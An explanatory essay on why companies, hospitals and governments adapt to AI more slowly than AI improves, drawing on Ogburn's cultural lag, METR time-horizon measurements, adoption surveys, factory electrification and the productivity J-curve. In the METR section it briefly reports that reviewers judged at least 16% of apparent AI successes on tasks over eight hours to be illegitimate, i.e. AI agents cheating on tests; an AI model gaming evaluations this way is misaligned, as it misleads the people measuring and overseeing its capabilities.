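# Why organisations and governance lag behind advances in AI, and how they can keep pace

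## The claim that AI outpaces organisations, and what it means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve within months, while the companies, public bodies and laws that have to deal with them usually take years to change. Legal scholars call the law's part of this mismatch the pacing problem, and sociologists have for a century used the term cultural lag for a wider version. People disagree about whether the mismatch matters and whether anyone should try to close it, either by speeding up institutions or by slowing down the technology.

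Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave the claim its current form in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that AI models could barely produce a sensible line of code four years earlier, but by 2026 they wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. He says policy "moves very slowly", often for good reasons, because governments hold grave powers and should not use them in haste. But the US Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei thinks that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for systems that do the work of millions of brilliant people at once. He fears that the first government actions on AI are "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

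Part of the delay was deliberate. In 2023 and 2024 the risks were still unclear, and Amodei thought a law written then would probably miss them. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people can seldom foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic therefore backed laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei now wants outside testing of the most powerful models to be compulsory, and wants the government to be able to block their release. He says Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that exposed serious cybersecurity risks, proved the dangers are real.

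Amodei has a stake in the matter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* says his proposals were sure to stir up accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance or uses frightening scenarios as marketing. These accusations concern his motives, and anyone can check the speed of AI and of legislation without trusting him. But the figure of a year is his own estimate, and he gives no calculation for it.

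### Capability, adoption, ways of working and governance

People who say that institutions lag behind AI may be referring to any of four things, each of which changes at its own speed. A hospital that buys an AI system to read chest scans can serve as an example.

Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. For the scan-reading software, it might be the share of tumours it finds in old scans whose diagnoses doctors already know. Capability can rise as soon as the supplier finishes a new version, before any patient has benefited.

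Adoption is the use of AI by people or organisations in their actual work. England's large-scale attempt to adopt AI for reading chest scans ran behind schedule. In July 2023 NHS England, which leads the public health service, launched a £21 million fund to put the software into 66 of the 124 trusts that run acute hospitals. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) followed ten of the twelve regional networks that bought it. Contracts were due by November 2023 and working systems from December, but the three networks studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024. The software was in clinical use in 24 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025, a year and a half after the planned start.

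Ramsay and colleagues describe mostly organisational causes, which have little to do with how well the software reads a scan. The regional networks chose the product but had no authority to sign contracts for the trusts. Losing bidders disputed the decisions, some through legal challenges. IT systems and approval procedures differed between trusts, and staff with full clinical workloads had little time for meetings and training. Some members of the selection panels doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart.

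A way of working is the set of steps, roles, approvals and staffing by which an organisation gets a job done. A hospital can switch on the scan reader without changing any of this. The same radiologist still reads every scan in the same order, and looks at the software's markings as well. The way of working changes only when, for example, scans that the software flags as urgent are read first, or the hospital sets a rule for who decides when software and radiologist disagree. The figure of 43 trusts therefore measures adoption, but gives almost no information about ways of working. The fuller evaluation could not provide it either. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues report in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (2026) that the software arrived too late for them to study its use in practice or the staff's experience of it.

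Governance means the rules and oversight that steer how AI is built and used, whether a company or a state sets them. In England, suppliers of AI tools for reading scans had to satisfy national requirements on medical devices, data protection and computer security before they could bid. Local assessments of data protection and patient safety followed before the tools were used on patients. In this case governance was partly ahead of adoption and helped to slow it. Ramsay and colleagues suggest simpler governance processes, among other improvements.

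The complaint that governance lags can therefore mean either that no rule exists yet for a new risk, or that an existing rule was written for a slower flow of products. Amodei makes both complaints in the same essay. He wants more binding rules for AI models, but for the drugs that AI may help to discover, he worries more that regulators will delay the benefits. A drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail. A new testing requirement can fill a gap in the rules, but it would not speed up approvals, which would take fewer or quicker steps.

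Lag here means the time between a change in AI capability and the matching change in ways of working or governance. Deciding which change matches a new capability takes judgement, a problem the concept of lag has had since it was first proposed.

### Ogburn's cultural lag

The American sociologist William F. Ogburn introduced the term cultural lag in 1922. He distinguished material culture, meaning houses, factories, machines and other physical things, from adaptive culture, the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to those things. When material culture changes, adaptive culture needs to change too, but it usually does so later. Ogburn called the time in between, when old rules still cover new conditions, a period of maladjustment. In his terms, the scan reader is part of material culture, and the hospital's rota, its approval procedures and the law on medical errors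 are part of adaptive culture.

He worked through one example at length, workplace injuries in the United States. When people worked with hand tools, accidents were few, and the law of negligence, which let the injured person sue whoever was at fault, dealt with them tolerably. Machines caused many more accidents, and from the 1840s the courts also gave employers strong defences. A worker could lose the case because he had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been careless himself, or had been injured through a fellow worker's carelessness. The problem was finally remedied by workmen's compensation, which pays almost automatically and doesn't require anyone to prove fault.

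Ogburn dated the change in material conditions to between 1850 and 1870 and the change in the law to about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century. He estimated that about 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910, assuming the accident rates of the 1910s also held in earlier decades. He thought compensation laws would have prevented some of those deaths by giving employers a reason to make work safer. Ignorance does not explain the delay, since Germany had such a scheme in 1884. Once American states began to act, they moved fairly quickly. None had a general compensation law in force before 1910, but 42 of the 48 had one by the beginning of 1922.

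The end of this lag is easy to date because the law that closed it is in the statute books, but its beginning is harder to date. Saying that it began by 1870 assumes that there were already enough accidents to warrant a new kind of law, and a mill owner of the time might have disagreed. Ogburn knew this, and warned that a proposal for reform does not by itself prove that a lag exists. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the idea's long life, reports that it stayed popular from the 1920s through the 1950s even though critics had soundly attacked it as subjective. C. Wright Mills, another American sociologist, complained in 1959 that talk of lag passes off opinions about what ought to have changed as facts about the order of events. Amodei's "year out of step" is open to the same complaint, unless one says which rule should have been in place a year ago and why.

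The standard objection to Ogburn is that he assumed technology leads and society follows. Godin (2010), in *Innovation Without the Word*, a history of Ogburn's work, finds a great deal of evidence for this. In 1938, Ogburn wrote that technology is likely to determine what people do. Godin also finds many qualifications, and notes that from the mid-1940s Ogburn put more stress on other causes and on people's relative freedom to choose. Ogburn also allowed that the influence can run the other way. The encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* mentions his example of India in the early years of Buddhism, where religion drove change in the rest of the culture. By 1957, in a definition that Godin quotes, Ogburn no longer specified which part changes first. He wrote that a lag occurs whenever one of two connected parts of culture changes earlier or further than the other and leaves them less well adjusted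 than before.

Some scholars of science and technology make a more radical version of the objection. The abstract of the University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26* rejects the idea that law follows technology, arguing that the two shape each other from the start. The English scan readers support this to some degree. A public fund created much of the demand, public requirements decided who could bid, and the networks in the study chose just two of the sixteen suppliers that bid. This is a good reason not to treat AI as something that develops independently of law and government. But it doesn't remove the difference in timing, because a government that helped create a technology can still be years late in dealing with its later effects.

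### The argument in four premises

The case for doing something about the lag has four premises:

1. AI capability improves fast.
2. Organisations and governments adapt more slowly.
3. The resulting gap does harm that waiting will not cure.
4. Speeding up governance or slowing AI can narrow the gap.

The case for action depends mostly on showing that adapting slowly to AI causes harm, because a difference in speed between AI and institutions is not harmful in itself. A hospital that skips the first two versions of an AI scan reader and buys the third may do better than a neighbour that bought the first.

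Amodei bases his claim about the speed of AI on the scaling laws, the regular improvement in models as developers train them with more computing power. He says more than a decade of evidence supports them. Results that levelled off from one generation of models to the next would count against his claim, as would gains that appeared only in tests. If each new AI scan reader scored higher on the usual test images but did no better on scans from an ordinary hospital with older machines, the capability that matters to patients would not be improving.

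The claim that institutions are slow would be in doubt if they often changed their procedures and rules within months of a new capability, or if they were slow only because the products were not ready. The English figures support the claim, with some reservations. They measure delay against a timetable that allowed five months from the launch of the fund to the first working systems, and a more generous plan would have produced a smaller delay. Ramsay and colleagues add that the obstacles resemble those that other healthcare innovations have met. Hospitals therefore seem slow to adopt new things in general, and if AI is different, it is because the next version arrives before they have finished installing the last one.

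Waiting may not cure the harm, either because the damage is permanent, as it was for the men who died before compensation laws arrived, or because new gaps open faster than old ones close, which Ogburn expected to happen if inventions kept coming at an increasing rate. The premise would be weaker if late adopters caught up without lasting loss, or if early adopters suffered more from immature tools than cautious ones lost by waiting. The scan-reading software does not settle the question. If it finds cancers earlier, England's year and a half without it led to avoidable deaths, but if it misses cancers, the delay saved some lives. The systems came so late that the evaluation could not establish which was true.

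The idea of narrowing the gap from either side is older than AI. In 1933 President Herbert Hoover's committee on social trends, with Ogburn as research director, recommended better coordination to slow changes that came too fast and speed up those that lagged. Godin reports that Ogburn and his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan put the median time from an invention's origin to its readiness for the market at 33 years. He also reports that in 1937 Ogburn thought the interval before full use was long enough for study and planning. Amodei does not count on having that much time. He asked for faster rule-making in June 2026 and, later that year, for slower development as well.

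Hurried rules that address the wrong risks would be evidence against speeding up governance. Amodei describes a similar problem at Anthropic. He says that when the company writes a fixed list of safety requirements for its future models, items that matter very little are likely to take up 95 per cent of the compliance work, while some of the largest risks are not on the list. The case for slowing AI would be weaker if developers elsewhere carried on regardless, or if institutions didn't use the extra time. Ogburn's own case suggests they might not, since American legislators had the German scheme as an example for a quarter of a century before the first general state law took effect.

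## How fast AI improves and how fast organisations take it up

The most widely cited measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself usually works several times faster.

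### How METR measures the time horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. For the rest it relies on estimates. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that can carry out many steps by itself, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

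p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the agent's probability of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half.

A 50% success rate can come from very uneven results across tasks. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

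METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year (LessWrong, *metr time horizons now 10x year*). A later set of tasks gave a doubling time of about 129 days, or just over four months, for models since 2023 (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the newest doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

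This was faster than some specialists expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with about a one in five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The best model METR had measured at that point had a horizon of about five hours. In early March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

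The horizon of any single model is much less certain than the trend. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the growth rate stays the same. An error that increases with task length would change the growth rate. Such an error could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

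Cheating is also a bigger problem on longer tasks. Metavert reports that on tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

The doublings also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

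### Test scores and real work

The main weakness of the time horizon is that its standard tasks are tidier than most jobs. Each is self-contained, and a computer can check the result. The human completion times are also those of newcomers, who need longer than colleagues who already know the project. METR says agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when the work is scored on its overall quality instead of by an automatic test.

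The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Performance is uneven even within software work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models.

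Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference. He estimated METR horizons for 80% success, instead of 50%, from the models' scores on other benchmarks and compared them with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

The factor of 33 is about five doublings. If it stayed constant, real work would be some 18 months behind the tests, at 3.6 months per doubling, but would improve at the same rate. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the test trend implies. If he is right, the doubling time itself would be wrong for real work, which would be a more serious objection to the claim that AI improves fast. But four months is a short period, and Naam acknowledges the criticism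 that his conversion may be unsuitable and some of the internal tasks may be impossible.

Evidence from Anthropic points the other way. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing part of the research. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Rapid improvement is well established for tasks that a computer can check. AI is also improving at other work, but nobody has a comparably good estimate of how fast.

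### How many firms and employees use AI

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that share was flat.

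These figures differ partly because they measure different things. The Census figure is a share of firms, so a bakery with five employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000. If big firms are more likely to use AI, far more than a quarter of employees may work for a firm that uses it. Gallup counts people, and its broader figure includes those who only used a chatbot to shorten a few emails last year.

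McKinsey's figure of 37% is higher than the Census Bureau's quarter, though it should be the lowest of all, because McKinsey asks about results and a company can hardly profit from AI it does not use. This shows that the two surveys cover very different companies. McKinsey's respondents must use AI much more than the average American business does.

AI has spread faster than earlier technologies. Four years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, half of American employees use AI at least occasionally, whereas electric motors took decades to spread through factories. But uptake can still be slow relative to what AI can do, which is the sense of lag used here.

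The objection does show that one should not compare growth rates directly, because a share has a ceiling. If a quarter of firms use AI, that share can double only twice, while the time horizon has no such limit. Adoption of any fast-improving technology would therefore look slow by this comparison. A fairer measure is how long a capability exists before organisations benefit from it. McKinsey's figure stayed at 37% even though models had improved greatly in the year before the survey, which suggests that this takes a while.

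Individuals may also adopt AI before their employers do. The gap between Gallup's 53% and the Census Bureau's quarter is consistent with this, though it could also arise if most users work for large firms. If individuals do adopt first, people adapt to AI quickly but their organisations don't. An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot has adopted AI, but the firm's approval steps and records haven't changed. AI is therefore used sooner, while oversight falls further behind.

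### What companies say about their own oversight

In late 2026, the Diligent Institute and the law firm Wilson Sonsini surveyed about 200 general counsel and other senior legal executives. Nearly 60% said that AI adoption was moving faster than governance in their organisation (Sugue, 2026, *AI adoption outpaces governance, legal leaders warn*). Some 41% did not yet have a basic framework for governing AI: 14% had no formal approach and 27% were still writing policies. Respondents rated their boards' readiness to oversee AI risk at 2.9 out of 5. In 67% of the organisations, lawyers reviewed AI vendors and related questions such as privacy, but only 23% of legal teams regularly briefed the board or senior management on AI risks.

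A framework does not seem to be enough to keep governance from falling behind. Even if every respondent without a framework said governance was falling behind, nearly a fifth of the sample would still have a framework and say the same.

The sample is small, and about 70% of respondents work for organisations based in North America. The Diligent Institute's parent company also has an interest in the result, because it sells software for governance, risk and compliance and was advertising new AI features for it two months before the survey came out (Diligent, 2026). Wilson Sonsini sells legal advice on the same problems.

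Other surveys suggest the same, but their sponsors often have similar interests. Paragon Legal (2026), which supplies companies with temporary lawyers, found that 56% of organisations lacked formal AI governance. The accounting and consulting firm PwC surveyed about 600 directors of US public companies for its *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026). Among those who wanted to replace a fellow director, 39% gave insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21% a year earlier. Yet only 27% of directors called specialised expertise, such as knowledge of AI, very important in a new board member, while 81% said the same of fitting in with the board's culture.

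These surveys agree, so many companies probably have weak oversight of AI. But the surveys are poor evidence of how quickly that oversight responds to new capabilities, because they record opinions at a single moment.

### What a delay amounts to when capability doubles

If capability, measured by the time horizon, doubles every d months and an institution takes T months to respond to a change, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in the meantime. A new law could plausibly take 36 months. Over that period, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 35 with METR's original doubling time of seven months, 512 with a doubling time of four months, and 1,024 with one of 3.6 months.

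Small changes in speed therefore matter a great deal. If d is four months, halving the response time to 18 months cuts the factor from 512 to about 23. Slowing AI until it doubles every eight months, while keeping the response time at 36 months, has the same effect because the factor depends only on the ratio of T to d.

The gap between AI and institutions can widen, as people often say it is, even if institutions respond as quickly as ever. Suppose that government is a year behind, as Amodei estimates, and that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. If AI can now complete 40-hour tasks, the rules suit the five-hour tasks of a year ago. The five-hour and 40-hour figures are close to the actual ones for the beginning and end of 2026.

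| | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest tasks AI can complete | 40 hours | 320 hours | 2,560 hours |
| Tasks the rules were made for | 5 hours | 40 hours | 320 hours |
| Difference | 35 hours | 280 hours | 2,240 hours |
| Ratio | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Because the institution is always exactly one year late, the ratio stays at 8, but the difference grows eightfold every year because every quantity in the table does. The ratio increases only if AI improves faster or institutions respond more slowly. For a three-year response, the fall in the estimated doubling time from seven months to about four raises the ratio from 35 to 512, even if no legislature becomes slower.

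A 512-fold increase in the length of tasks does not mean that AI becomes 512 times as dangerous or useful. Some rules also need no revision as AI improves. For example, a hospital's rule that the radiologist has the last word when the scan-reading software disagrees can stay in place through many new versions of the software, though better software may eventually make it a bad rule.

### Three lags instead of one

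T combines several kinds of delay. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) separates them for embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that use AI to act in the physical world.

Observational lag is the time until the authorities can reliably see where the machines are in use and how they affect work. In Liu's example, robots take over moving the goods in a warehouse while people still pick and pack them. Employment statistics show no change because everyone still has a job, even though the tasks, pace and hours may be different. The usual figures on robots do not help much either. In 2024, factories worldwide had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees, but that figure does not show which tasks the robots took over.

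Institutional lag is the time between a verified signal and a substantive response. Liu counts a change in an enforceable duty, a formal review by a regulator or a funded support scheme as a substantive response, but not a public statement or a preliminary consultation. Distributive lag is the time between a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment and help reaching the people affected. The three lags often follow one another, but they don't have to. A government may have excellent data and still do nothing, or it may react quickly to the few deployments that companies report to it. Liu therefore also wants to measure what share of deployments companies report.

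Liu's method partly answers the old complaint that lag is a matter of opinion, because it names events that people can date. Someone still has to judge when a signal counts as verified, though. Liu also starts counting when organisations deploy a machine, which leaves out the time between a new capability and its first use. There is also little data to apply the method to so far, since Liu acknowledges that general-purpose embodied AI is still mostly in research, pilots or early commercial use, and that figures on its deployment are sparse.

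The distinction between observational and institutional lag is useful inside companies too. Jaeger (2026) reports in *AI gains ground in third-party due diligence as vendor AI oversight trails* that only 38% of organisations track how their suppliers and other third parties use or govern AI. The others have an observational lag, and a faster approval committee would not help them with supplier AI they do not know about. If a company's lawyers have reviewed a risky product but never brief the board, the lag is institutional, because the company already has the information.

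## Why new tools pay off only after work is reorganised

In McKinsey's surveys, the share of companies that report any effect of AI on profit stayed at 37% while the models improved greatly. Economists usually explain delays like this by saying that a new tool does little for a firm until the firm reorganises its work around it, which takes much longer than buying the tool. Their usual example is the electrification of American factories, which took about 45 years.

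### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs this history largely from the engineering journals of the time. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

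Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Manufacturers at first replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts, belts and rows of machines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the machinery inside ran as before.

During the 1890s, some manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. At General Electric's plant in Schenectady, 43 motors turned a total of about a mile of shafting. Managers could now stop one department without stopping the rest, and put machines that did related jobs in the same room. New factories also took shapes that would have been awkward with long shafts, such as the one the Keating Wheel Company built in 1897, which had six wings at right angles to the main building.

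The last step was to put a motor on every machine and take out the shafts. Firms could then arrange machines in the order the product needed them. Cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been, the rooms were lighter and cleaner, and a firm could extend its plant without rehanging shafts. Manufacturers told engineering societies that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machines and number of workers, according to a 1901 summary by F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University.

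Many of these firms had bought motors because salesmen promised to cut their coal bills. Early buyers found afterwards that the other savings mattered more. Energy was usually only 0.5 to 3% of a product's cost, so even a large saving on it made little difference.

Steam engines provided about 80% of the capacity for driving machinery around 1900, and electric motors provided 78% in 1929. Manufacturing output per hour grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year after. Each average covers three decades or more, so Devine's figures for single years show the timing better.

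| | Electric motors' share of drive capacity | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors went from almost nothing to more than half of all capacity, yet output per hour rose by only 28%. It rose by 72% in the next ten years, so the number of motors cannot explain the jump. Devine attributes the jump to factories giving each machine its own motor, which he says became the usual arrangement only after the First World War. His evidence for that date is indirect, because nobody counted which factories used which arrangement. He inferred it from what engineers were still debating, the design of machine tools and the growth of the electricity companies.

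### Why factory owners waited

Most owners who kept their shafts were acting sensibly. David and Wright (1999) argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that change was slow before the 1920s largely because it did not pay to replace factories that still worked.

Suppose an old steam plant makes a product for $80 in wages, fuel and materials. A new electric plant would cut this to $65, but the new building and machines would add $25, bringing the total to $90 per unit. The owner of the old plant should keep it until it wears out, because he has already paid for it. A newcomer has to build a plant either way. If both kinds cost the same to build, he would pay $105 per unit with steam and $90 with electricity, so he should choose electricity. Devine found that electricity companies did have less success with firms that already generated their own power than with firms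 putting up new buildings.

Waiting had other advantages. Giving each machine its own motor required five to seven times as much motor capacity as sharing one, since each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products to individual motors. Cheap power from central stations came later. Factories generated 64% of their motors' electricity in 1909, but by 1919 they bought 57% of it. An owner who modernised in 1922 instead of 1902 got cheaper power, better machines and a choice of proven layouts to copy.

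### How far the comparison with computers and AI holds

The economic historian Paul David used this history in *Computer and Dynamo* and a better-known 1990 article to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity. He advised thinking in long periods and remembering that the path from one way of producing things to the next depends on accidents of history.

David later qualified his own account in work with Wright. They call a purely technological explanation of the 1920s inadequate, because the labour market changed at the same time. More than a million Europeans a year had arrived in the United States in the decade before 1914. The war stopped this, and Congress then restricted immigration. After 1920, the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers chose their workers more carefully, workers changed jobs less often,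 and managers had a strong reason to get more out of each hour of work. David and Wright think electrification and expensive labour reinforced each other.

David and Wright do have evidence that electricity mattered. Productivity growth sped up in the 1920s in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a general cause, and output per unit of capital improved more in the industries that electrified more. But wages also rose across the whole economy, and we cannot test whether the surge would have happened if labour had been cheap. If it needed both electricity and higher wages, firms that reorganise around AI cannot count on a similar surge. David and Wright also had doubts about the category of general purpose technologies, inventions such as steam and electricity that are used in most industries and keep improving. Other economists had listed more of them than seemed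 plausible in the span of history.

Two further differences between AI and the electric motor have opposite effects on reorganisation. Rewriting a procedure costs much less than building a factory, which should make reorganisation faster this time. But motors did much the same job in 1929 as in 1900, so a good layout stayed good for decades. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold during a two-year reorganisation. A procedure designed around the weaknesses of today's models may be out of date before staff have learned it. Electrification is good evidence that tools and work have to change together, but we can't use its 45 years to predict how long the change will take with AI.

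### Complementary investment and the productivity J-curve

Complementary investment is spending on the layouts, skills and procedures without which a new technology yields little. In the factories, it paid for new buildings, cranes and redesigned machine tools. For AI, *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) lists data infrastructure, retraining and redesigned processes. It describes manufacturers whose productivity fell when they first installed AI because the tools did not fit their existing way of working. Productivity at these manufacturers improved only after they had made the complementary investments.

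Few large American companies seem to have reorganised their work around AI. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) cites a study of the S&P 500, an index of large listed companies, covering 2016 to 2025. In that study, 11% of the companies had deeply integrated AI into their business processes, and 10% used it in production or in delivering services.

Much complementary investment never appears in the accounts as investment. A firm that buys a server records it as an asset. But when ten employees spend a year working out how to handle insurance claims with AI, the accounts show only their salaries and fewer claims handled, even though the new procedure may be worth more than the server.

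The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) what this does to productivity statistics. Productivity here means output relative to all the labour and capital that go into it. In slightly simplified form, their result is

m = a − i·g + u·k

Here m is measured productivity growth and a is true productivity growth. Unrecorded investment equals a share i of measured output and grows at the rate g. The know-how and procedures it has built up earn a share u of income and grow at the rate k. The second term lowers measured growth because statisticians don't count this investment as output. The third raises it later, when the know-how and procedures help produce goods that statisticians do count.

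Suppose true productivity grows by 1% a year throughout. Early on, firms spend 3% of output on unrecorded reorganisation and double that spending within a year, which takes 3 percentage points off measured growth. Their existing procedures generate 1% of income and grow by half, which adds 0.5 points. Measured productivity therefore falls by 1.5%. Some years later, when the reorganisation is mostly complete, spending on it is again 3% of output but is falling by 20% a year, which adds 0.6 points as people return to ordinary work. The accumulated procedures now generate 4% of income and grow by 5%, which adds another 0.2 points. Measured growth is now 1.8%, though true growth is still 1%. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

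The J-curve can explain why productivity figures are weak even when a technology is useful. But the figures would also be weak if the technology were useless, and a believer can always say that the upturn is still to come. To distinguish the two cases, researchers have to observe the reorganisation itself or follow the same firms long enough to see whether they recover.

### Early losses and later growth in American factories

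For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a compulsory survey of factories, and used the answers of about 28,500 plants for 2021. They also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, and tracked their growth to 2021. The data predate ChatGPT. AI in these factories meant, for example, cameras that spot faulty products and software that schedules production or predicts when a machine will need repair. About 23% of plants used AI.

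McElheran and colleagues combined each plant's answers into an index of AI use. They report results per standard deviation of the index, a common measure of how much plants differ from one another. Among plants similar in size, age, management, other software and much else, one standard deviation more AI use went with 1.3% lower productivity. When they compared each firm with itself in 2012, assuming that practically nobody used AI then, the loss was about 2%.

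A third method, which used an instrumental variable, gave a loss of 44%. Well-run plants may adopt AI more readily, so ordinary comparisons could hide some of the damage. An instrumental variable can avoid this problem because it affects how much AI a plant uses but has no other influence on its productivity. McElheran and colleagues used a question about barriers to AI, and compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise with plants whose managers did not.

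The size of the estimated loss depends heavily on the method. Plants that reported no lack of expertise used only slightly more AI, by 0.08 standard deviations, and their labour productivity was about 6% lower. The method attributes the whole 6% to that small difference in AI use, then multiplies the 6% about twelvefold to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation. After adjusting for each plant's capital, the estimated loss is 44%. If even part of the 6% had some other cause, the true loss would be much smaller. McElheran and colleagues partially check for other causes by looking at workshops that make small custom orders and at firms with a single plant. In both groups, managers who reported no lack of expertise did not use more AI, and their plants were not clearly less productive.

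Even if the estimate is right, it applies only to the roughly 3% of plants in the sample that adopted AI but would not have done so if they had felt short of expertise. These plants were more likely than average to belong to a firm with several plants, but less likely to be highly digitalised or to share a site with headquarters. They may therefore have had poor data to train the software on and little help from headquarters. For most plants, a loss of 1 or 2% is a better estimate.

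The losses were more than an accounting effect. The instrumental-variable results suggest that AI led plants to hold more half-finished goods, buy more robots and cut staff, as one would expect if they were reorganising production.

The losses were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old. Older firms also did worse when each firm was compared with its own earlier performance, a comparison that does not depend on the instrument. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the loss at older plants to management practices that these plants gave up. The largest declines were in how often ordinary workers reviewed performance figures and how well they knew the production targets.

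Such practices collect what workers know. At one car factory that McElheran and colleagues cite, line workers wrote problems on whiteboards, and managers used the notes to improve production for everyone doing similar work. A plant that adopts predictive software and lets the whiteboards lapse may lose more than it gains. This is plausible, but the survey recorded each plant's practices alongside its use of AI in 2021. The claim that plants abandoned these practices because of AI is an inference from comparing plants, since nobody observed the change.

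Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still in business in 2021 grew faster over those four years. AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, while employment in the sector shrank by 1.5%. It was also associated with about 0.5% more growth in sales and about 0.3% more in sales per worker. Younger plants did better, with labour productivity growing by roughly 2% more.

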